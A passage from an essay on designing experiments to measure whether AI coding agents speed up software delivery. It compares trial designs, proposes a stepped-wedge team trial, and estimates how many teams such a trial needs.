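The number of tasks required is another difficulty. METR's first trial used a similar design with 246 tasks, and its confidence interval was 37 percentage points wide. A trial with the same amount of variation would need about 1,700 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change.

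For measuring delivery time, the biggest weakness of comparing tasks done with and without AI is that both kinds wait for the same reviewers. Suppose agents produce so many drafts that the wait for a review grows from one day to three for all tasks, including those done by hand. The comparison then shows no difference in waiting time, and the company may conclude that AI has saved time even though every feature reaches customers later than before.

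### Which design answers which question

This problem goes away only if the groups in a comparison don't share a queue, which is the main argument for comparing whole teams.

| Design | Question it answers | Main bias | Does it measure lead time? | Does it measure colleagues' checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise tasks | Does AI make a given task faster? | People withhold or abandon tasks | Poorly, because tasks share a queue | Hours per task, but not the longer queue |
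| Randomise people | Does a person with AI get more done? | People refuse to go without AI | Poorly, if teammates share reviewers | Only in part, for the same reason |
| Randomise teams | Does a team with AI deliver sooner? | Teams without the tool use it anyway | Yes | Yes, if reviewers record their hours |
| Staggered roll-out | What changes after adoption? | Early adopters differ, unless a lottery sets the order | Yes, if records include the start of work | Waits and comments, but rarely hours |
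| Matched adopters | Do adopters produce more than similar people? | People adopt tools when a busy period begins | Rarely | Rarely |
| Surveys | What do people believe has changed? | Misjudgement, and who chooses to answer | Only from memory | Only from memory |

Randomly assigning people, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI keeps participants from holding back tasks they don't want to do without it. But METR expects this design to make refusals a bigger problem, since half the participants would have to give up AI completely. It also needs a larger sample, because differences in speed between programmers don't cancel out as they do when everyone works both ways.

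Very large companies can routinely run randomised trials. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes how Meta tested a tool that suggests code in response to reviewers' comments. Before releasing the tool to everyone, Meta ran two randomised trials to check that it did not lengthen reviews. Engineers changed how the tool worked for its users after investigating problems, and the second trial found no slowdown. Such a trial measures colleagues' time directly, but only at one stage of delivery.

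A staggered roll-out is easier to arrange because nobody has to go without the tool for good. But when people choose their own starting date, early adopters can be very unusual. At the company with the doubling goal, they were already opening nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues. He et al. therefore compared each developer with their own earlier record. They did not try to estimate the effect of the goal itself, because it applied to everyone from the same day and they could not separate its effect from that of anything else that changed then.

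Comparing the same person's weeks of high and low AI use can overstate AI's effect, because people also use a coding tool more when they have more coding to do. Research by Heilman and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that 16,223 Microsoft engineers opened roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Some of that increase may come from having more coding to do in those weeks rather than from AI.

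Repeated surveys lose participants between rounds. Vella and Blincoe had 158 eligible participants in their first round and could match only 95 of them to responses six months later. If people who had given up on AI were less likely to return, the second-round results would be too favourable to AI.

### A trial that a company could run

A company with 16 teams of eight engineers might want to know whether autonomous agents shorten delivery time. If all the teams already use some AI and few would agree to stop, a trial would compare the new agents with the current tools.

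In this stepped-wedge trial, the company collects data for three months before any team gets the agents. A lottery then decides the order in which teams get them, with four more teams starting every two months. All the teams have the agents by month 10, and the trial runs to month 12. Teams that share reviewers should start together, or the longer review queue will also affect teams still waiting for the agents.

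The main outcome is lead time, the time from the start of design work until users have the feature. A product manager should record both the start date and the date of the original request, so that programmers can't make lead time look shorter by delaying the official start. Features in progress on a team's starting date should be counted in the period in which work on them began. If a feature has been in progress for 60 days when the trial ends, it should stay in the data as taking at least 60 days.

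People from other departments could rate the size of each feature from its description, without knowing which team will build it. The ratings would show whether teams with agents had begun to choose smaller features. Shore's method of estimating before the random draw doesn't work here, because every team knows whether it has the agents.

Faster delivery is of little benefit if more of the software is broken, so the trial also counts the defects that users or staff find within 90 days of each release, including the last. For one week each month, everyone who reviews the team's code, including people outside the team, records the hours they spend on it. Automatic records cannot replace these reports. Bots produced about 38% of the review records at the company that He and colleagues studied, so such records need cleaning even to measure how long code authors wait for a review. Counting a bot's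 instant reply as the first review would hide the time spent waiting for a person.

A year may be too short to detect effects on maintenance. In *Measuring AI’s Unintended Consequences*, Shore (2026) recommends tracking the share of effort spent on things customers would willingly pay for, as opposed to bug fixes, incidents and manual releases. As a vice-president, Shore had managers note twice a week what each team was working on. Trends still took three to six months to appear, and Shore needed a year to be confident of a lasting improvement. A team could inflate this share by labelling repairs as features.

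### How many teams would it take?

The weak point of this trial is its size. For a simple comparison in which half the teams get the agents and half don't, the number needed in each half is roughly:

teams per group = 15.7 × (s/d)²

Here d is the change in lead time that the company wants to detect, and s is the standard deviation of the teams' average lead times, both as percentages of the mean. The factor of 15.7 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

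We can make a rough guess at s from Flournoy and colleagues' data, which cover 11,398 people at 216 organisations in 2022, before agents existed. Their fitted model implies that one person's typical cycle time in a month has a standard deviation of about 0.9 times its mean. Eight people over six months provide 48 such figures. If these were independent, the team's average would still vary by 0.9/√48, or about 13%. A spread of 20% or 30% is probably more realistic, because this calculation ignores lasting differences between teams, and because people who depend on the same reviewers and release dates will tend to have their slow months together.

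| Spread between teams (s) | Teams needed to detect a 10% change | Teams needed to detect a 20% change | Smallest change 16 teams can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 54 | 14 | 18% |
| 20% | 126 | 32 | 28% |
| 30% | 284 | 72 | 42% |

Even the best case requires 54 teams, or more than 400 engineers. The median organisation in these data had 130 people, enough for 16 teams. A staggered start should somewhat reduce the number of teams needed, because every team supplies data both with and without the agents. The size of the reduction depends on how steady each team's lead time is from month to month.

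A company should nevertheless expect to be looking for a change of about 10%. In the same data, people's cycle times were only about 8% shorter when they coded on one more day a week than usual. A company with 16 teams could easily run a careful trial and find no significant difference, even if there were a real improvement of that size. It could still test a salesperson's claim that agents halve delivery time, because it would probably detect a change that large even with a spread of 30%.

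Smaller companies could get a more precise answer by pooling their teams. The analytics records that Chen and Stratton used already cover 718 companies. If a few dozen such companies randomly assigned their teams' starting dates and measured lead time from the same starting point, they would have enough teams to detect a 10% change.
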